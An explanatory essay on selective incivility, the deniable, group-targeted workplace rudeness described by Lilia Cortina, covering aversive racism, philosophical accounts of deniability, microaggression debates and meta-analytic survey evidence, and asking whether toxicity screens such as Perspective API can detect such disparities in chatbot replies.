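# Selective incivility and toxicity screening: can deniable, group-targeted disrespect be detected?

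## What is selective incivility, and what has it to do with toxicity screening?

Selective incivility is rudeness, usually at work, that some social groups experience more often than others. Lilia Cortina, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, set out the theory in *Unseen injustice* (2008), an article on how sexism and racism can persist in organisations disguised as everyday rudeness. A toxicity screen automatically scores a text for rudeness, hate or abuse and flags it if the score is above a set threshold. Researchers apply these screens to chatbot output as well as online comments.

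Two people join a company in the same week and write to the same colleague to ask how to claim back a train fare. One gets the reply "Fill in the travel form and attach your receipt. It takes about a week." The other gets "It's the travel form, as the staff handbook explains. You'll need to attach the receipt, obviously." Both answers are correct and neither contains an offensive word, but the second is slightly belittling. If its recipient complained, the colleague could reply, perhaps truthfully, that he was in a hurry, that he wanted to point her to a useful handbook, or that he writes to everybody like that.

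If a colleague gives a man the plain answer and a woman the belittling one, that shows very little, because the colleague may just be having a bad morning. But if, over a year, the women in that office got belittling answers to the same questions twice as often as the men, bad mornings would be a poor explanation. Someone reading the messages one at a time would miss this evidence, because it lies in the comparison between the two groups. The problem is much the same when a chatbot gives the answers.

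### What counts as incivility

In ordinary speech, incivility can mean almost any bad behaviour, but researchers use the word more narrowly. *Tit for tat?* (Andersson and Pearson, 1999) introduced the concept of workplace incivility and defined it as "low-intensity deviant behavior with ambiguous intent to harm the target" that breaks a workplace's standards of mutual respect. ("Deviant" here means only that the behaviour departs from a norm.) Examples in *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and Workplace Incivility* (Zurbrügg and Miner, 2016) include interrupting someone and leaving a person out of the friendly side of professional life. Each of the definition's three parts affects whether incivility can be detected.

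Low intensity means that the act is minor and involves no violence, threats or screaming. Cortina, Hershcovis and Clancy (2021) point out in *The Embodiment of Insult* that the label fits isolated behaviours, and that small acts can add up to great harm over time. A complaints procedure that asks how serious each incident was will therefore tend to record each one as minor.

Incivility breaks a particular workplace's norm of mutual respect. A one-word reply may be normal on a trading floor and rude in a school office, so the words alone do not always show whether an act was uncivil. *Two-dimensional assessments of civility and incivility at work* goes further and holds that how the affected person experiences a behaviour ultimately determines whether it was uncivil. That seems too strong, because it would mean that nobody could take offence by mistake and that a slight could not be uncivil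 if its target failed to notice it. Andersson and Pearson's version allows for both mistaken offence and unnoticed slights, because it appeals to a standard that colleagues share.

Incivility differs from aggression because its intent is ambiguous, whereas an aggressor clearly means to do harm. *Workplace Incivility and Turnover Intention in Organizations*, in reviewing the concept, explains that an observer can put an uncivil act down to personality, oversight or ignorance, and the person responsible can call any harm accidental. *To complain or not to complain*, a study of workers in Australia and Singapore, gives the example of someone who does not say "thank you". They may have forgotten, but the person who expected thanks may still take the silence as rude. The definition requires only that the intent is unclear, so the offender may intend the harm, may not, or may not know.

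Deniability, the availability of a credible innocent explanation for an act, is therefore part of the concept, and an act without such an explanation is something else. Cortina, Kabat-Farr and colleagues, in *Researching Rudeness* (2017), draw this as a scale that runs from low intensity and high ambiguity to high intensity and low ambiguity. They place incivility and microaggressions (small slights and indignities towards members of oppressed groups) at the ambiguous end, and bullying and harassment at the other. Their diagram also puts ordinary courtesies at the ambiguous end, such as holding the lift for someone or writing "thank you" at the bottom of an email. A person can therefore be uncivil by omitting a courtesy, which leaves no words on the page for anyone to object to.

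### What "selective" adds

Incivility need not target a group. A boss who is curt with the entire staff is uncivil but, as far as anyone can tell, not biased. Cortina argued that incivility can also be a form of modern discrimination, in which people who openly reject prejudice still treat groups unequally when something other than prejudice could explain their behavior.

Researchers use the word "selective" in two ways. Gloor, Okimoto and colleagues (2023), in *How Identity Impacts Bystander Responses to Workplace Mistreatment*, count incivility as selective if certain groups experience more of it, or if the uncivil acts relate to the target's social group. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose a firm's customers snap at whoever works on the front desk, and most of the people who work there are women. The women experience more incivility, even though the customers don't care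 whether the receptionist is a woman. Or suppose a man talks over a colleague because she is a woman, but does so only once in his career. His act relates to her group, but a single incident won't show up as a difference in rates between groups.

Detection becomes manageable when selective incivility is defined by rates, as incivility that members of some social groups experience more often than members of others. Suppose a manager interrupts men in 10 of every 100 contributions they make in meetings, and women in 15. If the women would otherwise have been interrupted at the same rate as the men, a third of the interruptions they experienced were surplus. There is no way to tell which third from the interruptions themselves, and the manager may not know either. The disparity (the difference between the groups in how often the treatment occurs) can therefore be definite even though every instance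 is open to dispute.

A disparity alone does not prove prejudice, as the front desk example shows. The women in the meetings might speak for longer, or later in the day when everyone wants to leave. Much of the difficulty in inferring discrimination from a difference in rates is in addressing such alternative explanations.

### Language models, screens and thresholds

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, at each step picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then adjust it so that its continuations serve as helpful answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get differently worded answers. The text so far also includes whatever users have revealed about themselves, such as a name, a dialect or a mention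 of a husband, and any of these can in principle change the tone of the reply.

A definition of incivility written for office workers does not settle whether a language model can intend harm. Incivility from a chatbot is still deniable, because a condescending sentence has many innocent explanations, such as chance, the phrasing of the question, or a general tendency to over-explain.

Developers and researchers use toxicity screens to check more output than any person could read. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has run since 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. A program sends it a short text, and a model trained on texts that people had labelled returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will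 probably make somebody leave the conversation. Its makers designed the tool for online discussions, but researchers also use it to evaluate language models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collected 241 papers that use or study the tool and found 61 that used it in such evaluations, to label what the models wrote or to pick out potentially offensive inputs.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the screen flags a text. Coral, which makes commenting software for news sites, at one time set the default at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless remarks, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores separate abuse from harmless remarks perfectly. The choice matters a good deal for mild rudeness, which probably scores lower than open insults if it registers at all.

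On paper, then, incivility is within the scope of such a screen, since "rude, disrespectful" could serve as a rough definition of the workplace term. But Perspective scores a text in isolation, and Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves out the sender, the target and the conversation around it. The input includes neither the woman who asked about her train fare nor the man who got the plain answer.

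### Overt abuse, implicit derogation and group-neutral slights

How much that omission matters depends on the kind of text. Overt abuse is text with slurs, insults or threats that a reader can recognise from its words, such as "Nobody asked you, you idiot". The reader doesn't need to know who wrote it or to whom, except in unusual cases such as friends teasing each other.

Implicit derogation demeans a group without slurs or insults, as in "They've hired a woman, so that's the brochure photo sorted." Each word is harmless. The reader has to infer the insinuation that the company wanted her for show and not for her work, which takes some knowledge of what people say about women's appointments. But the sentence does mention a woman, so a reader with that knowledge can find the evidence in the text, even if it takes more skill to extract.

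A group-neutral slight is a dismissive or condescending remark that mentions no group and could be addressed to anyone, such as "Let me put that more simply for you." It may be unkind, or it may be exactly what a confused person wanted to hear. A perceptive reader could well judge it condescending in context, and perhaps a good screen could too, but neither could find sexism or racism in the wording, because it contains none. If the speaker says it to everybody, it is a mannerism. The bias shows only when one compares the replies that different people got to the same question and finds that some groups hear the remark more than others.

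A toxicity screen can fail on such a remark in two ways. It can miss the condescension, which a better screen might detect. Or it can detect the condescension but give the remark the same score whoever received it, so the score doesn't show whether the remark reflects bias. Improving how screens analyze single texts would not fix this second failure.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. "Your English is very good" mentions no group and would be a compliment to a student of the language. Said to a colleague of Asian descent who grew up in Leeds, it implies that she is a foreigner. An observer who knows the recipient and some background can largely recognize this slight without comparing how others are treated. Many slights, such as "You'll need to attach the receipt, obviously", cannot be recognized this way.

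### How large is a difference?

If this kind of bias shows only in comparisons, we need a way to judge how large a difference is. Raw averages are hard to interpret. For instance, Zurbrügg and Miner asked American law professors how often in the past year a coworker had done any of nine uncivil things to them, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (frequently). It is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.12 points on that scale is large.

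Researchers usually judge the size of such a gap by comparing it with how much individuals differ. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In that survey the standard deviation was 0.60. If women had averaged 1.62 and men 1.50 (invented figures), d would be (1.62 − 1.50) / 0.60 = 0.2.

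By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If women's and men's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen woman will have a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and about 71% of the time at d = 0.8, compared with 50% if the groups do not differ. These percentages are only rough guides, because real incivility scores cluster near "never". Someone who knows only a handful of colleagues would therefore hardly notice a small difference, but in a large organisation it adds up to many incidents.

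The same arithmetic works on the scores from a toxicity screen. Suppose a chatbot's replies to women average 0.06, its replies to men average 0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.05, so d is again 0.2. If no reply scores above 0.3, a screen with a threshold of 0.8 flags nothing, and an engineer who looks only at the flags will conclude that the chatbot is polite to everyone. The scores themselves still show the disparity, provided they respond to this sort of slight, which is a big assumption.

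A single disrespectful remark can be explained away, whether it is made in an office or by a chatbot. This may make detection impossible, or it may defeat only methods that judge one remark at a time.

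## How can bias show itself as rudeness that is easily denied?

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from rejecting job applicants because they are Black or because they are women. Open statements of prejudice have also become rarer and can now get people fired. Yet racial and gender disparities persist in American organisations, and Cortina proposed that selective incivility could help sustain them. Her theory builds on what psychologists had learned about prejudice that people no longer openly admit.

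### From open prejudice to modern discrimination

Old-fashioned racists say openly that Black people are less intelligent and that white people should have the better jobs. Theories of symbolic racism and modern racism concern people who would reject both statements. *Racialised professionals' experiences of selective incivility in organisations* (Ozturk and Berber, 2020) describes them, in its summary of this research, as people who believe strongly in competition and individual effort, oppose measures to redistribute opportunities, and do not think of themselves as racist. Modern sexism is the similar belief that women are as capable as men, that discrimination against them is over, and that those who still complain want special treatment. The political scientist Paul Sniderman and the psychologist Philip Tetlock objected in 1986 that someone can oppose affirmative action on principle without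 disliking anybody. Researchers who count such opposition as racism in a questionnaire would then be assuming what the questionnaire is meant to find out.

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's theory of aversive racism, also from 1986, largely avoids this objection because it concerns people who support equality. Aversive racists sincerely believe in fairness but have negative feelings about Black people that they are unaware of. Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues (2008) trace this combination partly to American culture, from which people absorb egalitarian values but also stereotypes, which they often accept without question.

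Someone like this does not want to catch themselves discriminating, so the theory predicts that they will do it only in certain situations. If a decision has an obviously right answer, they choose it, because anything else would look like racism to them and to others. If the right answer is unclear, or they have a reason other than race to point to, they can treat a Black person worse and attribute it to that reason.

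Dovidio and Gaertner tested the prediction in a hiring experiment published in 2000. White students at an American university assessed a candidate for a job as a peer counsellor. The candidate's qualifications were strong, weak or ambiguous, and the file indicated whether the candidate was Black or white. The researchers ran the study in 1988–89 and again ten years later with new students. When the qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, the students did not discriminate against the Black candidate. When the qualifications were ambiguous, 76% of the students who saw a white candidate recommended hiring, against 45% of those who saw a Black candidate with the same qualifications. The later students reported less prejudice than the earlier ones, but the gap for ambiguous candidates appeared in both periods.

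At those rates, 55 of every 100 Black candidates with an ambiguous file would not be recommended, compared with 24 of every 100 white candidates. So 31 of the 55 refusals would not have happened at the rate for white candidates. But all 55 students who refused could point to a real weakness in the file, and most of them would probably believe that it was their reason.

Cortina applied this reasoning to everyday conduct. A person who is curt with a Black colleague can nearly always find another reason for it, much as the students could find a weakness in a middling file. But this is still an analogy, and the students had time to think about their recommendation, whereas people interrupt someone or forget to greet them in a second or so. I would not assume that the wish to look fair guides behaviour in the same way at that speed. If it has less effect, manners would be more biased than hiring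 decisions.

### The person, the organisation and society

Cortina's model puts the causes of selective incivility at three levels. At the level of the individual, some causes are emotional and others are cognitive. People who feel uneasy around members of another group, or think less of them, may keep conversations short and forget to ask them to lunch. Everybody also sorts people into groups, and someone who saves small courtesies for "people like us" will treat outsiders worse even without disliking them. Stereotypes lead to slights too. For example, a man who assumes that women don't understand accounts may explain them to the woman who prepared them.

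People can treat groups unequally for different reasons. In Ozturk and Berber's account of the theory, some people know that they are biased and disguise it as general rudeness, because employers punish racism much more severely than bad manners. Others believe that they are egalitarian and don't notice their biases. Still others have no bias, open or hidden, but copy colleagues who marginalise minorities. Ozturk and Berber interviewed 22 ethnic minority professionals in Britain and found something like the first two patterns in their descriptions of white colleagues. They divide these colleagues into "strategic coverers" and "honest liars".

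An organisation can raise or lower selective incivility through its norms, its leaders and its policies. Norms seem to matter for rudeness in general. Cortina and colleagues cite a study in which men were more likely to be uncivil if their workplace tolerated it. Leaders can restrain biased employees or give them an excuse. Ozturk and Berber cite hiring research in which people with modern racist attitudes favoured white candidates when an authority figure had offered them an apparent business reason to do so.

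A policy that bans discrimination deters slurs, but a biased employee can switch to rudeness, which the ban doesn't clearly cover. A rule that all staff must treat each other with respect would make the switch less attractive, because a curt reply would be an offence whoever received it. Managers would still have to enforce that rule evenly, and they may be as biased as their staff.

Later researchers have added to the list of conditions. *Selective incivility* (Kabat-Farr, Settles and Cortina, 2020) introduces studies that look at group processes, the mix of men and women in a workplace, status and power, and whether people deal with each other in person or online.

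At the societal level, the model includes a history of discrimination, customary gender roles, and differences in power between groups. Cortina and colleagues recall that their first article on incivility, in 2001, already proposed that people with less social power run a higher risk of mistreatment. A junior employee can rarely be curt with a director without risk, so if most directors are white men, other people will receive most of the rudeness, even if nobody in the building is prejudiced. This is still selective incivility under the definition based on rates, though it is not what most people mean by prejudice. An employer who wanted to reduce it would need to change who gets promoted, or how directors may speak to juniors, more than what anyone thinks about race.

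The levels also interact. A prejudiced man has fewer opportunities to act on his prejudice under a strict manager than under one who laughs along. Events outside work can have a similar effect. Several years after the Brexit referendum, Ozturk and Berber concluded from their interviews that growing intolerance in society was indirectly but sharply increasing incivility inside organisations. They interviewed only people from ethnic minorities and had no earlier figures for comparison, so their findings show how the change felt to interviewees but not how large it was.

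### Three denials

Martin chairs a project meeting. Amina, an engineer, is explaining why a delivery will be late when Martin says "Yes, I think we've got the idea" and turns to the next item. She complains that he was deliberately rude to her because she is a Black woman. Martin can deny that he was rude, that he meant to be, or that her race or sex had anything to do with it.

Suppose Martin denies that he was rude. He says that meetings here move fast and that a chair who cuts people short is doing his job. This defence appeals to workplace norms, so evidence about those norms can rebut it. If colleagues agree that speakers normally get to finish, or if Martin apologised last month for cutting off a client in the same words, then he was rude by the company's own standards. People who have sat through other meetings could settle the question, but a transcript of this one wouldn't be enough.

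Martin may instead concede that he was rude but say he didn't mean it, because he was watching the clock and thought Amina had finished. Such excuses are often true. Cortina and colleagues review evidence that exhausted or dissatisfied employees are more likely to be uncivil. They also quote Carol Jackson, a federal judge on the task force that commissioned their first survey. She found it hard to say how often such behaviour is intentional and how often it comes from what her grandmother called "no home training". Amina will rarely have the evidence about Martin's state of mind that she would need to rebut his excuse, such as a message he sent to a friend before the meeting or proof that he carried on after someone pointed out the habit. But a charge of selective incivility doesn't depend on proving intent, because people who don't notice what they are doing, or who merely copy others, can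 produce a disparity without intending one.

Finally, Martin may say "I'd have done that to anyone." He could admit to being rude, even on purpose, and still deny that Amina's race or sex had anything to do with it. What he said to her mentions no group, so it can't disprove this. But he has made a claim about how he treats other people, and someone can check it. If he cuts off white men just as often when their explanations are as long as hers, his denial stands. If he lets them finish, he needs another explanation, such as that Amina repeats herself, and someone can check that too. If the men always get to finish, brisk chairing can hardly be the norm in his meetings, which also weakens his denial of rudeness.

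Martin also can't easily combine his denials. If he says he didn't notice he was interrupting, it's hard to then claim that he interrupts anyone who talks for that long.

A supervisor's general reputation will affect whether people believe him when he denies bias. In the experiment in *Slights, snubs, and slurs*, 387 American participants read about white supervisors who treated Black subordinates in ways that ranged from subtly to blatantly discriminatory. The researchers told some participants that the supervisor had always treated subordinates fairly, and others that he had a history of unfairness. Participants gave the supposedly fair supervisors more benefit of the doubt. That is sensible if the reputation rests on a real record, but a supervisor may have the same reputation when nobody has kept track of his slights.

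### How good does a denial have to be?

Martin's explanations are believable. Philosophers and psychologists who study deniable speech have been more interested in denials that work even though hardly anyone believes them. Most of their examples are insinuations, in which a speaker hints at something without saying it.

*The Logic of Indirect Speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why people hint, using the example of a driver who wants to bribe a police officer. A corrupt officer will recognise a veiled offer, but an honest one could not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. In an invented example, a ticket costs $100, a bribe $50 and an arrest $2,000, and half of all officers are corrupt. A driver who offers nothing pays $100. An open bribe costs on average (50 + 2,000) / 2 = $1,025, because half the time it leads to an arrest. A hint costs on average (50 + 100) / 2 = $75, because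 an honest officer just writes the ticket.

An employee who wants to belittle a colleague without losing his job is in a similar position, with the personnel department as the honest officer. So the model fits people who knowingly disguise their bias, but not people who are unaware of it. A veiled bribe fails if the officer doesn't understand it, whereas Martin's interruption can harm Amina even if it contains no hidden message.

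A definition by the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou (2023) covers both kinds of people, because it concerns what the audience knows and not what the speaker wants. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* illustrates it with a case adapted from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Barbara, a white estate agent, is showing a Black couple round an expensive suburb and suggests that they might be "more comfortable" in a nearby town, which is historically Black. Dan, one of the couple, asks whether she is saying this because they are Black. Barbara says that has nothing to do with it, and Dan finds her denial outrageous. But on Dinges and Zakkou's first version of the definition, Barbara has deniability if Dan still doesn't know what she meant after she has denied it, and he can find her denial very implausible without knowing that it is false. Their final version defines deniability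 relative to a particular response. For example, Barbara has deniability with respect to a discrimination complaint if Dan's evidence is too weak to justify one.

Suppose a biased chair cuts women off in 15 of every 100 contributions and an unbiased one in 10. If Amina began by thinking it as likely as not that Martin was biased, one interruption should raise her estimate to 15 / (15 + 10), or 60%. That may justify keeping notes, but not making an accusation. More observations could move the estimate well above or below 60%, so on this account Martin can plausibly deny bias only while people know little about his other meetings.

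Berstler argues that there is another kind of deniability, which remains even when everyone knows what the speaker means. In her example, Lucy glares at Michael, her rival in a university department, and says she knows that nobody would ever dream of breaking the confidentiality of their meetings. Everyone understands that she is accusing him. But the department has an unspoken rule that colleagues may be as hostile as they like through hints, as long as nobody brings the hostility into the open. If Michael says the accusation hurt him, he is the one who breaks the rule. Berstler hypothesizes, without data, that polite American society may treat indirect bigotry the same way, which would help explain why people who object to an obvious insinuation get called crass or aggressive.

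Dinges and Zakkou prefer to explain such cases without a second kind of deniability. Perhaps Michael doesn't quite know what Lucy meant. Or perhaps he does know, but responding would be foolish because she controls a grant he needs, a situation they call untouchability.

It matters a good deal for Amina which of these explanations applies to Martin. If he is safe because nobody knows how he treats other people, a year of meeting records could end his safety. If a norm of silence or his power over everyone's promotion protects him, his colleagues may already know about his habit and do nothing, so better detection would add little. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler advises becoming good enough at indirect speech to hit back without breaking the norms. That might work for Michael, but it is less useful to Amina because Martin may not have been hinting at anything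 she could answer.

Deniability has limits even for skilled speakers. *Communication and deniability* points out that a speaker can in theory always deny what an audience inferred, but some denials are far more credible than others. A speaker would find it hard to pass off "Handsome armour. Not a scratch on it" as a compliment to a soldier. The Blog of the APA's *Philosophy in the Contemporary World* (2017) discusses Senator James Risch's questioning of former FBI director James Comey about President Trump's remark that he hoped Comey could let the Flynn investigation go. Risch stressed that hoping for something is not ordering it. The post objects that if even the most remote reinterpretation were enough to make a remark deniable, insinuation would be a "get out of jail free" card.

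Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* proposes a stricter test, under which speakers are accountable for a hidden message if every reasonable interpretation of their words commits them to it. I think Barbara might well be accountable under this test. Martin clearly would not be, since "I think we've got the idea" has many reasonable interpretations that have nothing to do with race or sex. A standard for interpreting words can therefore address a good deal of implicit derogation, but very few group-neutral slights.

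### Microaggressions and the dispute over them

The best-known concept for small deniable slights is the microaggression. The psychiatrist Chester Pierce coined the term in 1970, and the psychologist Derald Wing Sue and his colleagues made it famous in a 2007 article. They use it to mean a brief, everyday indignity that conveys a negative message to people of colour, intentionally or not. In the article, Sue, who is Asian American, describes boarding a small plane with a Black colleague and sitting near the front. Three white men boarded later and sat in front of them, but the flight attendant asked Sue and his colleague to move to the back to balance the plane. When Sue objected, she replied indignantly that she was only thinking of safety.

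Ozturk and Berber prefer selective incivility for research on subtle racism because microaggressions range from the subtle to the blatant and Sue's theory covers organisations and society less fully. For detection, I think the more important difference is how a researcher identifies a single case. To classify an act as a microaggression, the researcher has to find a demeaning message about a group in it. "Where are you from?" may contain one even though the question is polite. With selective incivility, the researcher can record that Martin interrupted Amina without deciding what the interruption meant, then look for bias by comparing how often members of different groups are interrupted.

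In 2017 Scott Lilienfeld, a clinical psychologist, published the most thorough criticism of microaggression research. He argued that the concept was too vague to study rigorously, and that researchers relied on the reports of people who felt slighted. He also argued that they had not shown that most members of minorities find the remarks classed as microaggressions offensive, that prejudice or aggression lies behind the remarks, or that the remarks cause the poor mental health associated with them. A person prone to negative emotions might both notice more slights and have poorer mental health. He called for a halt to microaggression training until there was better evidence.

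Sue replied that Lilienfeld had too narrow an idea of evidence and was dismissing what people of colour know from experience. That experience is good evidence that a remark hurt, but poor evidence of why the speaker made it, because the person on the receiving end usually can't observe the motive. In response, Jonathan Kanter and colleagues asked white students how likely they were to make various microaggressive remarks. Those who said they were more likely to make them also scored higher on measures of prejudice. This is direct evidence against Lilienfeld's point about prejudice, but only on average, so an unprejudiced student could still have made any given remark.

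This criticism also applies to selective incivility, but less strongly. Researchers can ask members of every group about the same acts, none of which refers to race or sex, so nobody has to agree on a hidden message. But the answers are still self-reports, and personality affects them. Cortina and colleagues cite a study in which employees whom coworkers rated as more neurotic reported more incivility. This would distort a comparison between women and men only if they also differed in neuroticism or in their readiness to report a slight.

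### Could any evidence count against the theory?

A sceptic might object that a theory of deniable bias can't be disproved, because both admitting bias and denying it would count as evidence for it. Ozturk and Berber come close to inviting this objection when they list "white defensiveness" against claims of selective incivility among the ways in which selective incivility appears. Some people are no doubt defensive because they are guilty, but innocent people also defend themselves, and they could never clear their names if every denial counted as a sign of bias.

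This seems to me correct about single acts. Cortina's theory can't establish that Martin's remark was biased, and nobody should use it for that. But the theory also predicts that some groups experience more incivility than others, and a survey or a count of interruptions could find no difference. If careful studies kept finding equal rates in workplaces where the theory predicts a disparity, it would be wrong.

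Because leadership, norms and power all affect the outcome, defenders of the theory could explain away equal rates in one company by its good leadership and in another by its mix of staff. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure those conditions and state their predictions before looking at the rates.

Unequal rates, however, would not prove that prejudice was the cause, as the front desk example showed. More specific predictions would help separate the explanations. If people express prejudice mainly when they can deny it, the disparity should be larger for ambiguous slights than for open insults, just as the gap in the hiring experiment appeared for ambiguous candidates but not strong ones. If people are disguising biases they know about, the disparity should shrink when an employer starts to punish rudeness. If they are unaware of their biases, it may shrink much less. Surveys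 of employees have mostly tested the simplest prediction, that the rates differ.

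## Are women and racialised people treated with more incivility at work?

On average, women and racial minorities report more incivility than men and white people, as Cortina's theory predicts. But the difference for women is very small, few studies have measured the difference for racial minorities, and nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires.

### A questionnaire that mentions no group

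Most studies use the Workplace Incivility Scale or an adaptation of it. In their history of the field, Cortina and colleagues recall that the scale began in the mid-1990s as part of a study of gender bias in the Eighth Circuit, a regional division of the US federal courts. The research team specialised in sexual harassment, but the judges and lawyers who had commissioned the study thought incivility was just as much of a problem. The team could find no existing measure, so they wrote their own questions, which they thought might at least serve as filler in a survey about harassment. About 70% of the court employees who replied had experienced some incivility in the previous five years. The researchers would have preferred to ask about one or two years, but some members of the task force feared that no one at such a respected institution would have been rude in that time.

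Respondents to the Workplace Incivility Scale mark how often colleagues or superiors have done certain things to them, such as putting them down or being condescending, paying little attention to their opinions, doubting their judgement on a matter they are responsible for, and leaving them out of professional camaraderie. The University of Michigan's *Workplace Incivility Scale* page lists a seven-item original from 2001 and a twelve-item revision from 2013. Researchers add up or average the answers to get a score.

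The incivility scale is useful for testing Cortina's theory because none of its items mentions sex, race or any other group. Some questionnaires on sexual harassment include the item "Put you down or was condescending to you because of your sex". To answer that, a woman has to know why her colleague was condescending, and with a deniable slight she usually can't. The incivility scale omits "because of your sex", so a woman's answer counts the same whether she thinks her boss is sexist or just bad-tempered.

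### Three organisations

*Selective Incivility as Modern Discrimination in Organizations* (Cortina et al., 2013) tested the theory in three American organisations. Among 369 employees of a city government, women's incivility scores averaged 10.45 and men's 6.97. That gives a d of about 0.4, so a randomly chosen woman would have a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time. Among 653 participants at a law enforcement agency, minority officers averaged 27.86 and white officers 25.87.

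The third survey covered 15,497 members of the US military, of whom the researchers analysed 8,146. Black women had the highest average score, at 19.85, followed by white women at 18.83, Black men at 18.07 and white men at 17.95. Race had no separate effect. The gap between Black and white respondents was only 0.12 points among men, but about one point among women. If the disadvantages of being Black and being a woman had simply added up, Black women would have scored about 18.95 (17.95 + 0.12 + 0.88). They scored 0.9 points higher, so the combination seems to have mattered more than the sum of the two disadvantages.

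The military survey's scale included harsher behaviour than the usual one, so some of what it measured was probably open hostility rather than incivility in the strict sense. The three organisations' scores can't be compared with each other because the scales differed.

The researchers also tested whether incivility might disguise ageism, and found no effect of age. This limits the theory but also counts in its favour, because a method that found a disparity for every group would be suspect.

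### Pooling the studies

Three organisations that agreed to a survey may not be typical. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving larger ones more weight. The most thorough one on this question, *A Meta-Analysis of Sex and Race Differences in Perceived Workplace Mistreatment* (McCord, Joseph and colleagues, 2018), gathered 329 samples comparing women and men, with about 245,000 people, and 70 samples comparing racial minorities with white employees. The samples covered mistreatment ranging from rudeness to physical assault. The differences below are effect sizes (d), and a positive number means that women or minorities reported more mistreatment.

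| Kind of mistreatment | Women compared with men | Racial minorities compared with white employees |
|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Mistreatment explicitly based on sex (first column) or race (second column) | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| All other mistreatment, including incivility | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The sex difference in reported incivility, estimated from 36 samples, is d = 0.06. At that size, a randomly chosen woman would report more incivility than a randomly chosen man only about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The race difference is larger, at d = 0.28. The corresponding figure is 58%, and minority employees would be about 1.6 times as likely as white employees to be among the tenth of people who report the most incivility. But that estimate comes from only six samples, with 3,179 people in all.

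The second row of the table seems to count against Cortina's theory. The largest gaps are in treatment that people explicitly connect with their sex or race, whereas if prejudice had become more hidden, one might expect them in treatment that mentions no group. McCord and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the claim that people now express bias more often through general mistreatment. They don't rule out that discrimination has become subtler, and suggest that researchers may need questionnaires designed to measure subtle discrimination.

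The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the two kinds of questionnaire would give different effect sizes even for the same incidents. Suppose everybody in a company experiences about 10 rude acts a year, with a standard deviation of 10, and sexism adds 2 more for the average woman. On a general scale, women average 12 and men 10, so d is 0.2. On a scale that covers only what happened "because of your sex", women average 2 and men 0, so if the standard deviation is 4, d is 0.5. The difference is 2 incidents in both cases, but the general scale also counts a lot of rudeness that has nothing to do with sex.

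This defence has a price, though. If women can tell which two incidents happened because of their sex, those incidents weren't very deniable.

A fairer test would compare incivility with verbal aggression that also mentions no group, such as yelling. If bias depends on deniability, the disparity should be larger for incivility. The race difference is larger for incivility (0.28) than for verbal aggression (0.08). But the verbal aggression figure comes from five samples, and its margin of error runs from −0.12 to 0.29, so the true values might be the same. Bullying, which is not subtle, also has a race difference of 0.33, from four samples. The sex differences show no sign of the predicted pattern, at 0.10 for verbal aggression and 0.06 for incivility.

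Men report slightly more abuse from supervisors than women do (d = 0.10) and more interpersonal conflict (d = 0.26). The conflict result is weak evidence of mistreatment, because most of those studies used a questionnaire that includes how often people get into arguments at work, and someone who starts arguments will score highly on it.

### Does the workplace matter more than the person?

Yao, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, pooled 105 samples on incivility, with 51,008 participants. Experiencing incivility had a correlation of 0.05 with being a woman and 0.04 with being in a racial minority, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

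If a sample has as many women as men, a correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to a d of about 0.1, which is close to what McCord and colleagues found. The same difference produces a smaller correlation when one group is much smaller than the other, so if a fifth of the employees belong to minorities, the correlation of 0.04 for race is also equivalent to a d of about 0.1. That is about a third of the 0.28 in the earlier meta-analysis, whose six samples could easily have given too high an estimate. Joseph, Mir and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on hospital staff in *Incivility experiences of racially minoritised hospital staff*. They note that another recent meta-analysis also found race to be a predictor of incivility, but they describe the evidence that minorities are more likely to be targets as conflicting, weak and limited.

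The strongest predictor of experienced incivility that Yao and colleagues found was an uncivil climate, meaning employees see rudeness as common or acceptable where they work. The correlation was 0.38. Part of this correlation is nearly circular, because the same people described both the climate and their own treatment, and someone whose colleagues are rude to her will naturally say rudeness is common. When one study of 637 people used the team's view of the climate instead of the individual's, the correlation fell to 0.27, which is still five times the figure for gender.

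A strong effect of workplace climate doesn't show that bias is weak, so it doesn't justify employers worrying only about general rudeness. Suppose that in a polite office men experience two rude acts a year and women three, while in a rude office men experience 20 and women 30. The office people work in predicts their experience much better than their sex does. Yet women experience 50% more rude acts than men in both offices, and the manager of the rude one is responsible for a gap of 10 acts per woman each year.

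Reducing rudeness overall would help the women in that office most if the proportions stayed the same. A correlation with climate can't show whether the proportions would stay the same.

### Who is rude to women?

Gabriel, Butts and colleagues (2018), in *Further Understanding Incivility in the Workplace*, asked whether men or women were mainly responsible for women's higher incivility scores, and found that women reported more incivility from other women than from men.

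Some of this may be a matter of opportunity. If seven in ten of a woman's colleagues are women and everyone is equally rude to her, women will commit 70% of the rude acts. But some women were also more likely to be targets than others. According to *Incivility at Work*, a University of Arizona news release about the research, women who described themselves as more assertive and dominant at work experienced more incivility from other women, while men who were both assertive and warm reported less from other men. So women seem to be penalised for departing from a gender stereotype, while men seem to benefit from partly departing from one.

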